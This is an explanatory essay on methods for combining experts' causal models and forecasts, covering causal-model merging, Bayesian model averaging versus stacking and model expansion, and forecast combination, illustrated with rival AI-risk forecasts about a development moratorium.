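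One of their cases concerns domestic violence. In one expert's model, arrest policy affects violence, violence affects whether the victim calls the police, and the call affects whether there is an arrest. In another expert's model, violence affects arrest directly, and arrest affects repeat violence through formal and informal sanctions. The first model dominates on arrest because it adds a step without changing how arrest depends on violence overall. The merged model runs all the way from arrest policy to repeat violence, which neither expert's model does.

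Alrajeh and colleagues prove that merging fully compatible models never creates a cycle, and that the order of merging doesn't matter. They also prove that every conclusion about one model's variables, including what an intervention would do, still holds in the merged model. If the models have different outside variables, this assumes the ones they don't share stay at their default values. The policymaker can also assess interventions that combine variables from both models. Averaging gives no such guarantee, as the moratorium example showed.

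Alrajeh and colleagues' method doesn't refute the impossibility result. They say it meets all of Bradley and colleagues' conditions except neutrality, which they consider unreasonable. But they merge only compatible models, so in practice they also restrict the inputs. This restriction is severe, because if two fully compatible models have the same variables, compatibility requires them to have the same equations too. Merging therefore combines what experts know about different things, but cannot settle a contradiction between experts.

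Models A and B fail the third condition. With the moratorium in place, the risk is 10% under one and 22% under the other, so neither can dominate on catastrophe. Two of the famine experts also have incompatible models. One thinks conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields, so conflict should make no difference to famine if yields stay fixed. The other thinks conflict also causes famine directly.

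### Confining a disagreement to part of a model

Full compatibility is rare, so Alrajeh and colleagues also developed weaker versions, which they illustrate with radicalisation in US prisons. They used a published study to build one model for Camp Hill, a state prison in Pennsylvania, and another for the Texas prison system. In both models, radicalisation depends in the same way on order in the prison, the boundary between the prison and potentially radicalising communities, and missionary leadership inside.

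In the Pennsylvania model, the causes affecting order are staff corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom to move around. In the Texas model, they are rapid growth in inmate numbers, the use of inmates to help keep order, and deprivation. Neither model dominates the other on order. The Pennsylvania model dominates on the boundary and on missionary leadership, where it includes causes missing from the Texas model, such as letting prisoners wear street clothes, which signal membership of a community, and letting religious leaders hold services freely.

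Alrajeh and colleagues aren't sure that the experts disagree about order. The experts may have looked at different causes, and a richer model might include all six, but the two models don't contain enough information to write its equation. Partial compatibility allows the merge anyway, with an incomplete equation that gives an answer only while the causes from one of the lists stay at their default values. A conclusion then counts as true only if it holds however the equation is completed.

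The alternative is to split each model into four parts, for order, the boundary, leadership and radicalisation, arranged so that no part influences an earlier one. The two boundary parts are fully compatible, so they can be merged even though the full models can't. The merged part implies that changing the rules on street clothes or religious services could change the boundary in both prison systems. If radicalisation requires all three factors, changing these rules could also prevent it. A prison authority could act on this without first settling what causes disorder.

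For Texas, though, that advice depends on why the Texas model has no variable for street clothes. Merging assumes that clothing rules stayed at some default there, so the expert had no chance to notice their effect. If clothing rules make no difference in Texas, the advice is wrong, and readers could not detect the mistake from the two models alone.

Decomposition also lets people reuse parts of a model. Alrajeh and colleagues discuss the deaths of two abused children in the UK, Victoria Climbié and Peter Connelly ("Baby P"). The experts in the Connelly case each knew about one area, such as the police, the courts or social services, and some of the same parts reappear in the model of the Climbié case. Alrajeh and colleagues suggest prioritizing interventions on parts that recur, since fixing them is likely to help in several cases.

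### Averaging after merging

When models remain incompatible, Alrajeh and colleagues assign probabilities to merged models. The policymaker decides how confident she is in each expert. She then lists every group of experts whose models are compatible and merges the models in each group. Each merged model's weight is proportional to the probability that the experts in its group are right and all the others are wrong, assuming that each expert's chance of being right is independent of the others'.

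They illustrate this with three models of famine. In the harvest model, conflict causes famine only through crop yields. In the direct model, conflict causes famine directly. The corruption model adds government corruption to the direct model as a cause of conflict. The direct and corruption models are compatible with each other, but neither is compatible with the harvest model. The policymaker's confidence is 0.4 in the harvest model, 0.6 in the direct model and 0.5 in the corruption model.

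| Experts who are right | Calculation | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harvest only | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 14% |
| Direct only | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |
| Corruption only | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 21% |
| Direct and corruption | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |

To find the probability that an intervention works, she adds up the shares of the models in which it does. If every arrow is strong enough to matter, preventing conflict helps in all four rows. Reducing corruption helps only in the last two, so it has about a 54% chance of working.

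This is still averaging, but it follows merging rather than replacing it. The policymaker works out what the intervention would do within each model before applying the weights, and she keeps the models. If she were equally confident in A and B, she would see an even chance that the moratorium would help or harm, instead of an average effect of zero.

The weights are open to question. The corruption model contains everything in the direct model, so it can't be right if the direct model is wrong. When that impossible row is removed, the chance that reducing corruption works falls to about 41%. The method also assumes that at least one expert is right, so it can't account for a cause that all of them missed.

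An unsure expert can submit several models and assign a probability to each. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) warns that a single graph may be too restrictive to capture even one expert's beliefs. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) argues for drawing on many people's causal knowledge, but cautions that merging their different graphs into one may hide valuable information.

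### Contradictions and gaps in focus

An expert's causal graph may have no arrow between two variables because she looked for an effect and found none, or because she never looked. She contradicts a colleague who draws the arrow only in the first case. In the second, the colleague's knowledge can fill the gap.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, tell these cases apart by asking each expert to list, for each variable, every possible cause she considered, including those she ruled out. One expert's model "can explain" another's account of a variable if the first expert considered at least the same causes and her model can reproduce each of the second's results under some background conditions. The merged model then uses the first expert's equation for that variable.

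In their example, a scientist wants to know when a chemical reaction occurs. A specialist in the reaction says it needs 9 units of the two reactants combined when it is freezing, 5 when it is cool and 4 when it is hot. A specialist in producing one of the reactants says freezing adds 2 units to its supply. The production specialist never considered whether temperature affects the reaction, and thinks it always needs 5 units. Under Alrajeh and colleagues' rules, the two models are incompatible. But the reaction specialist also expects 5 units in cool conditions, so that specialist's model can explain the simpler one. Likewise, the production specialist's model can explain the reaction specialist's simpler account of production. The merged model takes each equation from the specialist in that part.

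The merged model can make a different prediction from either specialist. Suppose it is freezing, and there are 4 units of one reactant and a normal supply of 3 units of the other. The reaction specialist would count 7 units and predict no reaction. The merged model adds the 2 extra units, reaches 9 and predicts a reaction. If the normal supply were 2 units, the total would be 8, and the production specialist would predict a reaction but the merged model would not.

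Models A and B contradict each other in this sense because Model A already accounts for the outside developers and treats them as too far behind to matter much. Model A could have produced the same numbers if its forecaster had studied only the leading companies and never thought about outsiders. In that case, the fix would be to add the outsiders to Model A. So before averaging two forecasts, it's worth asking each forecaster what they considered and ruled out.

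Merging two acyclic models by filling gaps can produce a cycle. Sometimes the merged model can't explain both originals, in which case Friedenberg and Halpern declare the originals incompatible and call for more experiments. A sufficiently flexible model can also explain almost anything by assuming different background conditions each time. In one of their examples, a single background condition accounts for all of the other expert's results, while in another the model needs 30. They suggest putting less weight on merged models that need many background conditions.

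### What merging requires

Both methods assume acyclic models, but a race between AI companies is a cycle, in which each speeds up because the other does. A modeller can remove the cycle by giving each year its own variables, so that one company's pace this year depends on the other's pace last year, but this requires many more equations.

Experts must also mean the same thing by the same variable. Alrajeh and colleagues assume this and don't cover cases where it fails. Two forecasters who both write "catastrophe" may have different events in mind, and merging their equations would then be a mistake. Schooltink and Zennaro handle one version of the problem, where models describe the same thing at different levels of detail. One of their wildlife models has red deer, fallow deer, wolves and eagles, while another has only a total for deer but includes human hunting. They map both onto a coarser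 model with deer, predators, squirrels and humans. In a simulation, merging the data this way gave a better estimate of how deer and squirrel numbers vary together than either dataset alone. But several joint models can agree with both originals, so even a consistent merge may leave some causal questions open.

In most real disputes, the hardest requirement to meet is having equations at all. The published accounts behind the domestic violence and prison cases contained none. Alrajeh and colleagues reconstructed the prison models from a written description, and in both cases they had to assume that the conditions on the equations held, so the cases illustrate the method more than they test it. Most arguments about AI risk are also made in prose, so someone would have to write the equations and check them with the people who made the arguments before finding out whether the models are compatible.

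If the experts then disagree about an equation, they can add a variable for which equation is correct. In the GDP example, Dietrich and List add a variable c that equals 1 if GDP is output per worker times the number of workers, and 2 if it is their sum. The "source of danger" variable did the same for Models A and B. Dietrich and List note that a group might reasonably average its estimates of output and employment but use the most common answer for c. An average of 1.5 for c would not correspond to any equation.

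## Bayesian model averaging and the case for a larger model

A variable that represents which model is correct needs a probability for each of its values, and so far we have guessed those probabilities. Bayesian model averaging calculates them from data. It is a linear pool in which each model's weight is its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data. Statisticians disagree about how far to trust these weights, and several critics would rather build a larger model.

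### Where the weights come from

Suppose there are K candidate models, M₁ to M_K, and some data y. Each model may have parameters θ, with a prior distribution that describes how plausible each value was before anyone saw the data. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under a model, averaged over that prior:

p(y | Mₖ) = ∫ p(y | θ, Mₖ) p(θ | Mₖ) dθ

Bayes' rule combines it with the model's prior probability to give the posterior probability:

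p(Mₖ | y) = p(Mₖ) p(y | Mₖ) / [p(M₁) p(y | M₁) + … + p(M_K) p(y | M_K)]

The prediction for any quantity Δ is then the weighted average of the models' predictions:

p(Δ | y) = p(M₁ | y) p(Δ | M₁, y) + … + p(M_K | y) p(Δ | M_K, y)

The update on the warning sign was a calculation of this kind. Models A and B had no parameters to estimate, so their marginal likelihoods were the probabilities they assigned to the sign, 0.8 and 0.1. Starting from equal prior probabilities, the posterior probabilities were 89% for A and 11% for B.

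### One true model or none

If exactly one of the listed models generated the data, and the prior probabilities are sound, the averaged prediction follows from the laws of probability. Draper criticised the habit of instead treating the best-looking model as known to be correct. *Bayesian Model Averaging*, an overview of the method, warns that this habit makes decisions riskier than people think, and gives examples in which averaging predicted new data better. Gelman and Rubin (1995), in *Avoiding Model Selection in Bayesian Social Research*, criticise much about how social scientists weigh models, but agree that averaging over a fixed set of models is better than picking one.

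Statisticians call a problem M-closed if one of the candidate models is the true source of the data, but nobody knows which one. In an M-open problem, none of the candidates is true and nobody can write down the true model. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, also describe an M-complete problem, in which a true model exists outside the list of candidates, but people use the candidates because they are easier to compute or explain.

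Models A and B form an M-closed list only if the world matches one of them. If the leading companies lack control and capable outsiders continue anyway, both models are wrong, and no weighting of the two can account for the missing case.

In an M-open problem, the weights still concentrate on one model as data accumulate: the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how far the model's log probability for new data falls short, on average, of the best possible. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that posterior probability can concentrate in this way without showing that the favoured model is literally true. It recommends keeping separate evidence of whether any candidate is adequate, for example by checking whether data simulated from a model resemble the real data.

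Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, describes the method as "soft model selection". It represents uncertainty about which single model produced all the data, and that uncertainty shrinks as data arrive. Minka was responding to a benchmark comparison in which Bayesian model averaging performed worst. In his example, a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles. Each hypothesis is that one of the circles marks the class. A majority vote of the three classifies every point correctly, but Bayesian model averaging shifts its weight towards whichever circle fits slightly better, so its accuracy falls as it sees more data. This would happen even if two circles had error rates of 20% and 19.99%. Minka's remedy is to apply Bayes' rule to combinations of the circles, so that the majority vote is one of the hypotheses.

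### Data with a mean of 3.4

Yao and colleagues show the difference with a simulation. The data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The analyst doesn't know this and considers eight candidates, all normal with variance 1, whose means are the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so none of them is right.

Under Bayesian model averaging, each observation y multiplies the odds of mean 3 over mean 4 by e^(3.5 − y). If the observations average 3.4, the odds for mean 3 are about 4.5 to 1 after 15 of them, 150 to 1 after 50 and 22,000 to 1 after 100, so the analyst eventually predicts from mean 3 alone.

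Stacking chooses the weights differently. It looks for the weights, none negative and adding up to 1, that maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log[w₁ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M₁) + … + w_K p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M_K)]

Here p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) is the probability density that model k gives to observation i when fitted to all the other observations. The formula scores the combined forecast, so a model can receive weight because it offsets another model's errors. The weights are not probabilities that the models are true. With plenty of data, stacking gives about 62% of the weight to the model with mean 3 and 38% to the model with mean 4.

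The analyst could also treat the mean as a parameter that can take any value. With a very wide prior, the forecast after n observations is a normal distribution centred on their average, with variance 1 + 1/n. We can calculate how these approaches compare directly from the set-up:

| Forecast | Mean | Variance | Average shortfall in log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True distribution | 3.4 | 1 | 0 |
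| Equal weights on all eight, no data | 4.5 | 6.25 | 0.68 |
| Bayesian model averaging, unlimited data | 3 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Stacking, unlimited data | 3.38 | 1.24 | 0.01 |
| Free mean, 200 observations | About 3.4 | 1.005 | 0.0025 |

Bayesian model averaging gives the correct variance but the wrong mean, so its forecasts have an average squared error of 1.16 instead of the 1 that their variance implies. Stacking gets the mean almost right by mixing two wrong distributions, but the gap between their means adds 0.24 to the variance. No choice of weights can fix this, because no mixture of the eight candidates equals the true distribution. The model with a free mean can match that distribution, and its variance approaches 1 as data accumulate.

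Across 500 repetitions, Yao and colleagues found that stacking gave a better log score than Bayesian model averaging at all but extremely small sample sizes. They also added copies of the candidate with mean 4 while keeping the sample at 15 observations. If all listed models start with equal probability, each copy adds to the prior weight on mean 4, so Bayesian model averaging did worse as the list grew. If those 15 observations average 3.4, five copies are enough to put mean 4 ahead of mean 3. Stacking was unaffected because a duplicate adds no new combination of models. Statisticians can also fix this problem in Bayesian model averaging with priors that split the weight among similar models.

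An M-closed list doesn't guarantee good weights either. In another simulation, Yao and colleagues compared 15 regression models, the largest of which was correct. With large samples, most methods settled on that model, but Bayesian model averaging did not. They attribute this to the priors on the regression coefficients.

### Weights that depend on the width of a prior

A prior can greatly affect a model's weight while hardly affecting anything else. Suppose one model fixes a quantity at zero, and its rival gives the quantity a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation A. The data give an estimate of 3, with a standard error of 1. The rival's estimate is 2.9997 if A is 100 and 3.0000 if A is 10,000. But if both models start at 50%, raising A from 100 to 10,000 cuts the rival's posterior probability from 47% to 0.9%.

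A model's marginal likelihood is its likelihood averaged over the prior. A wide normal prior with standard deviation A has a height of about 0.4/A near the values the data support, and widening it moves more of its probability to values the data rule out. The marginal likelihood therefore falls in proportion to 1/A, so raising A from 100 to 10,000 divides the model's weight relative to its rivals by 100. Gelman objects in *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging* (2011) that the weights depend crucially on untestable features of the priors.

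Gelman repeated the objection in a later blog post, *Nooooooo, just make it stop, please!* A commenter replied that a model with an arbitrary prior makes arbitrary predictions, so the fault is in the model. This is true of predictions made before seeing any data, which the marginal likelihood measures. Gelman answered that with a reasonable amount of data, changing the prior barely affects each model's conclusions. An analyst who used only one model would have no reason to choose carefully between 100 and 10,000, and might discover only when comparing models that the choice decides the outcome.

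Gelman and Rubin also object that a model's probability doesn't depend on what the model is for. They consider 100,000 observations with an average of 0.01, which is 3.16 standard errors from zero. The Bayesian information criterion, a popular formula for comparing models, gives a 68% probability that the true mean is exactly zero, even though the data contradict it. Zero might still be a good approximation, depending on whether a difference of 0.01 matters to the person using the model. Similarly, a model of AI development that leaves out the developers trailing the leaders might forecast next year's leading systems well but be useless for judging a moratorium.

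### Confident weights on the wrong model

The simulated weights become extreme long before they become reliable. If many analysts each draw 100 observations from the distribution with mean 3.4, about 71% will put more than 99% of the weight on mean 3, but about 7% will put more than 99% on mean 4, which is farther from the true mean than 3 is.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same behaviour in published research. A well-known macroeconomic study had compared nine versions of a model of the US economy, and one version had received 99% of the posterior probability. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the study's data 1,000 times to imitate other datasets that could have arisen. In 35% of the resamples, one version received more than 99%, but which version did so varied among five of the nine. The original researchers had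 continued with the base version, whose posterior probability was 1%.

Their other case was a brain-imaging study of how three regions interact when people hear intelligible speech. The published analysis put the probability that the sound signal enters through one particular region at 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects, a noticeable share of the resamples gave conclusive evidence for a different region.

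Oelrich and colleagues then derived, for linear regression, how much the comparison between two models varies from sample to sample. It varies most when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each is flexible in ways the other is not, and when both underestimate how variable the data are. This suggests caution about rival accounts of AI risk, because even if somebody found data to weigh Models A and B, they would be comparing two simple and sharply different models. Their result covers regression rather than causal models of this kind, so it gives a reason to expect unstable weights but doesn't show how unstable they would be.

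Language models can now write the candidate models. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 250 statistical models from a description of each of three problems, then discarded duplicates and any that did not run. The problems were to predict annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires in US counties. With data from 20 counties, Bayesian model averaging put at least 99.8% of the weight on a single model for each problem, while stacking divided the weight among two or three. For hurricanes, stacking gave practically no weight to the model that had received all of it under Bayesian averaging.

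On 10 further counties, the two methods predicted about equally well, with hurricane scores of −5.983 for Bayesian averaging and −5.999 for stacking (higher is better). The test is small, but it gives no sign that Bayesian averaging's near-certainty in a single model was justified. Bhide and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the stacking weights capture the true uncertainty either. Any mixture is also limited to the range of models the language model wrote.

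### Building the larger model

The free mean in the simulation was a model expansion, since fixing it at 3 or 4 reproduces two of the candidate models. Gelman describes two regressions that explain the same outcome with different sets of variables. Instead of weighting them, he would fit one regression with both sets, using prior information to keep the coefficients plausible.

The larger model can include possibilities that no weighted average covers. Gelman and Rubin give the example of choosing between ordinary regression, which treats every observation as equally precise, and weighted regression, which does not. Boscardin and Gelman added a parameter that varies continuously between the two. Gelman and Rubin report that this larger model fitted better than either extreme or any average of them.

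Oelrich and colleagues' mathematics helps explain why a continuum of models is preferable. They report that Draper advised comparing widely different models that "stake out the corners" of the space of possibilities. They think this works well if the analyst can also fill the space between the corners with a dense set of models. If the analyst compares only a few isolated corners, the weights are very likely to be overconfident. In a continuous expansion, each model has close neighbours, so a small change in the data shifts weight only to nearby models.

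Bayesian model averaging is already a larger model of a limited kind. It has one extra variable, which specifies the correct model. Gelman accepts this description, and says the difficulties arise when the larger model has not been defined carefully. The "source of danger" variable in the moratorium example had only two values. To make it continuous, we could let s run from 0, which gives Model A, to 1, which gives Model B:

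- risk without a moratorium = 30% − 28 points × s
- risk with a moratorium = 10% + 12 points × s

At s = 0.5, both risks are 16%. The average of A and B gave the same figures, but here they describe a possible world in which the moratorium's benefits and harms cancel. If every value of s is equally likely, the moratorium's effect still averages zero, but its standard deviation falls from 20 percentage points to about 11.5. Small effects are now possible, though neither forecaster believed they were. Whether to allow them depends on the world rather than on statistical technique, and a continuum makes sense if the capability of outside developers comes in degrees. The straight lines are also an assumption, since the danger could instead jump once the outsiders reach some threshold.

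Some theories have no obvious continuum between them. A method for controlling AI systems might fail partially, but a proof that the method works is either valid or not. The choice between a sum and a product for GDP was also binary. A modeller can always invent a parameter that gradually turns one equation into the other, but the values in between may not describe anything.

### What expansion costs

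A larger model needs more data or stronger assumptions. Yao and colleagues compared stacking with a mixture model that estimates the weights and component parameters together, which they describe as the most straightforward form of continuous expansion. With samples of 4 to 50 observations, the mixture model predicted worse than stacking and took about 30 times as long to run. Expansion did best in the simulation with mean 3.4 because one extra parameter captured exactly what the candidate models lacked.

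Priors also become harder to choose in a larger model. In *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) generally favour the larger model, but point out that people find it difficult to think about many parameters at once and their joint effect on predictions. A mistake in one part of a complex model can also have strange effects elsewhere. They would use the larger model for prediction only after it had passed checks against the data.

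Gelman, in *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model*, concedes that averaging small models can beat fitting the large one if the analyst has to use uninformative priors. For incompatible models, he thinks it best to create a "supermodel" that continuously extends the original models, though he admits he doesn't usually do so. He has also said that when expansion isn't feasible, averaging can be acceptable if the weights are chosen for predictive fit.

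*Defensive Model Expansion for Robust Bayesian Inference* (Linero, 2025) proposes a way to limit the precision lost by using a larger model. It keeps a simple model and adds a flexible component, with a prior that pulls the component strongly towards zero. The component shrinks away if the simple model is right, but the data can make it larger if the simple model misses something, and its size then shows how badly the simple model fits. For extensions of linear regression, Linero proves that no precision is lost in large samples when the simple model is correct. In simulations, the expanded model performed as well as linear regression when the linear model was correct, and much better when the true relationship was curved. Linero does not consider the method a complete solution and still recommends checking the model.

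The larger model may also be wrong. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) explains that more data reduce the influence of a bad prior but generally do not fix a model with the wrong form. A continuous parameter can settle on one wrong value, just as eight candidates can settle on one wrong mean. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the dispute over how fast the universe is expanding, where measurements contradict the rate predicted by the standard cosmological model. More measurements of the same kind would not make cosmologists more confident in the model.

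Their alternative is to score the combined forecast, as stacking does, but across all the values of a continuous parameter. Ordinary Bayesian updating converges on the single value that fits best on average. The predictively oriented version weights each value by the share of the data it explains best. These weights still converge on one value if the model is right, but stay spread out if it is wrong, however much data arrives. With this method, the analyst can no longer use Bayes' simple rule to update on one new observation at a time.

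### The defence of model probabilities

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, reject the idea that Bayesian model probabilities make sense only in M-closed problems. In their view, the probabilities express how plausible the models are relative to each other, given background knowledge. Bayes' rule doesn't require one of the models to be true. If all the candidates fit badly, researchers should develop better ones and add them to the comparison.

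They also argue that the distinction between a model and a parameter is arbitrary. In their example, from research on tumour transplants in mice, a transplant succeeds with probability (1/2)^k, where k is the number of genes involved. An analyst can treat k as a parameter with ten possible values or as a label for ten models, and the arithmetic is the same. Someone who rejects probabilities for models because all models are wrong should therefore also reject probabilities for parameters, which stacking relies on.

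Their clearest example has 20 trials with 10 successes. One model restricts the success rate to below 25%, another to between 25% and 75%, and a third to above 75%. Bayesian model averaging, starting from a uniform prior over the rate, gives the middle model 99% of the weight. Stacking gives it none and splits the weight equally between the other two. Both methods predict a 50% chance of success on the next trial.

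Stacking does this because of the way it holds out data. Removing a success leaves 9 successes in 19 trials, so the middle model gives the missing success a probability of only 47.86%. It gives a missing failure the same probability. The two extreme models give each held-out result about 78% and 22%, which average to 49.82%. Stacking therefore favors the mixture for a tiny gain in accuracy, although both of its components are implausible. The weights would mislead anyone who needed to know the success rate in order to act.

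Gronau and Wagenmakers were replying to Vehtari and colleagues, who think real problems are almost never M-closed. Vehtari and colleagues argue that treating a problem as M-closed lets researchers ignore their uncertainty about how the process works, and that methods that assume it can be irretrievably biased. They would use stacking if no larger model is available, and if the comparison has no clear winner, they would average the models or expand them rather than choose one. Relative plausibility doesn't fully answer this objection. In the simulation, mean 3 is more plausible than mean 4, but an analyst who follows the weights still predicts worse than one who mixes the two.

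Gronau and Wagenmakers want model weights to show which theory the evidence supports, while Vehtari and colleagues mainly want weights that predict well. A decision about a moratorium needs both a sound forecast and a sound view of which causal model is right. Weights chosen by stacking could improve the forecast of the risk while misrepresenting what a moratorium would do.

### When there are no outcomes to learn from

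For human extinction, there are no outcomes to compare the models with, so the marginal likelihoods drop out of Bayes' rule and the posterior weights equal the prior weights. Bayesian model averaging then becomes a linear pool with weights that somebody chose, as in the no-data row of the simulation table. The arithmetic is still coherent, but no data shift weight towards better models.

Stacking is even less useful here. Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe is zero in one model and 1% in another. After 20 years without a catastrophe, Bayesian model averaging from equal weights gives the zero-risk model a weight of 55%. Stacking gives it 100%, and would have done so after one year, because the zero-risk model predicted every observation perfectly. Vehtari and colleagues derive the same result for a similar case and acknowledge that cross-validation assumes future data will look like past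 data, which is particularly doubtful for rare events.

Duplicate models cause the same problem here. Suppose an analyst splits Model A into three almost identical versions, keeps one version of Model B, and gives all four equal weight. The average risk becomes 23% without a moratorium and 13% with one. A policy that appeared to do nothing now appears to cut the risk by 10 points, although there is no new evidence. The analyst should therefore assign weight to each distinct causal account, regardless of how many versions of it exist.

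The results are also sensitive to priors. Observers can still see warning signs, and each model gains or loses weight according to the probability it gave them. If Model B had given the AI company's discovery a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1, Model A's weight afterwards would be 73% instead of 89%. The moratorium would then appear to reduce the risk by 9 points instead of nearly 16, even though neither of B's own risk estimates had changed. B's author may never have thought hard about the probability of that discovery, but it affects the result enough to need as much scrutiny as the headline forecast. Gronau and Wagenmakers recommend recalculating the weights under a range of reasonable priors, and they regard a drastic change in the results as useful information in itself.

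A lack of data is less of a problem for model expansion, because it mainly produces a set of possibilities rather than weights. That set can include the combinations that both A and B leave out. But Linero's safeguard works only if data can overcome the pull towards the simple model. Without data, an expanded model anchored to A will keep giving A's answers, and the modeller has to justify the extra parts on other grounds.

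Forecasters can score the models on nearer events, but this helps only if those events test the assumptions on which the models disagree. Models A and B might predict the pace of AI progress over the next year equally well but disagree about whether a moratorium would let less careful developers overtake the leaders. Their scores would not help forecasters decide between them on that question.

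## What scored forecasts show about averaging

Averaging has its strongest record on questions whose answers were later checked. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) studied two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that a combination could have a smaller average squared error than either forecast alone. At the time, most statisticians and businessmen with two forecasts tried to identify the better one and discarded the other. Bates and Granger argued that the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information.

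Two forecasts may differ because one uses information that the other ignores, or because they assume different relationships between the same variables, as models A and B do. Bates and Granger warned that in the second case, combining the forecasts does not necessarily improve on the better one, although it sometimes does.

### Correlated errors and bracketing

A forecaster is unbiased if their errors average zero over many forecasts. The variance of those errors is then the average squared error. If two unbiased forecasts each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of the two has an error variance of

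(1 + ρ) / 2

With a correlation of 0.2, averaging cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.6. With a correlation of 0.9, it only cuts it to 0.95. For n forecasts of this kind, the formula becomes [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n, which gets closer to ρ as n grows:

| Number of forecasts | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
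| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.90 |

Averaging forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, however many there are, can't reduce error as much as averaging two whose errors have a correlation of 0.2. Averaging doesn't reduce a shared bias at all, so if everyone's estimate is ten points too low, the average is also ten points too low.

Correlated errors can greatly reduce the benefit of averaging. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines models that forecast weekly COVID-19 cases. If the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, averaging would have produced a 97% improvement. The actual improvement was 34%, because the errors were highly correlated and most of the models were probably somewhat biased.

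Two forecasts bracket the truth if it lies between them. Suppose one person predicts 40 and another predicts 60. If the answer is 47, their errors are 7 and 13, but the average forecast of 50 is off by only 3. If the answer is 70, their errors are 30 and 10, and the average forecast is off by 20, the mean of the two errors. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, averaging does no worse than the average expert and can do much better when some forecasts bracket the truth. But Wang and colleagues point out that forecasts rarely do, because forecasters usually rely on overlapping information and similar methods.

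Probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 can't bracket the outcome of a yes-or-no question, because the outcome is always 0 or 1. Averaging still helps under the Brier score, thanks to an identity that Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, credit to Krogh and Vedelsby. If the forecasts are pᵢ, their average is p̄ and the outcome is y, then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

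The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree, and it can't be negative. In the moratorium example, Model A puts the risk without a moratorium at 30% and Model B puts it at 2%:

| | Model A | Model B | Mean of their scores | Score of the 16% average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No catastrophe | 0.0900 | 0.0004 | 0.0452 | 0.0256 |
| Catastrophe | 0.4900 | 0.9604 | 0.7252 | 0.7056 |

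Lower scores are better, so the averaged forecast beats the mean of the two scores by 0.0196 whether or not there is a catastrophe. But Model A does better than the average if there is a catastrophe, and Model B does better if there isn't. The identity holds for any two numbers, including random guesses, so an average that beats the typical forecaster doesn't show that the forecasters know anything. It's more informative to compare the average with the best forecaster, or with a simple rule such as assuming that current trends continue.

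By the same arithmetic, a prediction that is certainly wrong can have a lower expected squared error than one that might be right. If either A or B is right, the moratorium changes the risk by 20 percentage points, up or down. Picking one of the models at random gives an expected squared error of 800, because the error is equally likely to be 0 or 40 points. Predicting no effect, which neither model allows, gives a squared error of 400.

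### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A more accurate forecast should presumably get more weight. For two unbiased forecasts with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and a covariance of c between their errors, the best weight on the first is

w = (σ₂² − c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c)

Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 4 and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, so their covariance, c, is 0.4. The best weights are about 86% and 14%, which give an error variance of 0.91. Equal weights give 1.45, which is worse than the variance of 1 from using the better forecast alone.

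In practice, equal weights often match or beat weights estimated from past errors. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, after finding that the simple average was among the best methods for forecasting output growth in seven developed countries.

The best-known explanation for why equal weights often beat estimated ones is that weights are hard to estimate. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) describe how Smith and Wallis showed this for a case where the best weights are equal, so estimating them can only add noise. Frazier and colleagues add that the usual statistical tests often miss real differences. In one of their simulations, the best weights were 25% and 75%, but with fewer than 1,000 observations, the test detected an advantage over equal weights less than half the time. They argue that forecasters can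 avoid the puzzle by estimating the models and the weights together, where feasible.

In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Qian, Rolling and colleagues argue that researchers have also been comparing methods designed for different goals. The goal of "combining for adaptation" is to match the best candidate forecast without knowing in advance which it is, when that forecast is about as good as any combination could be. The goal of "combining for improvement" is to beat every candidate, when the candidates have different strengths.

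In the example of adaptation, one forecast uses the true model and the other ignores the relevant variable. If that variable accounts for as much variance in the outcome as the unpredictable part does, the simple average has 25% more squared error than the true model, however much data there is. In the example of improvement, each forecast uses a different one of two relevant variables, so each supplies information the other lacks. Improvement is a more ambitious goal than adaptation and requires more data. With plenty of data, the unavoidable extra error from estimating the best weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of forecasts, while the extra error from trying to match the best forecast grows only with the logarithm of that number.

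If Model A or Model B is right as it stands, choosing between them is a problem of adaptation. An equal-weight average will then be worse than the right model and better than the wrong one. Qian and colleagues list Bayesian model averaging among the methods suited to adaptation, but it needs data that can distinguish the models. Improvement on both models may be possible if the people behind each model know something the others don't.

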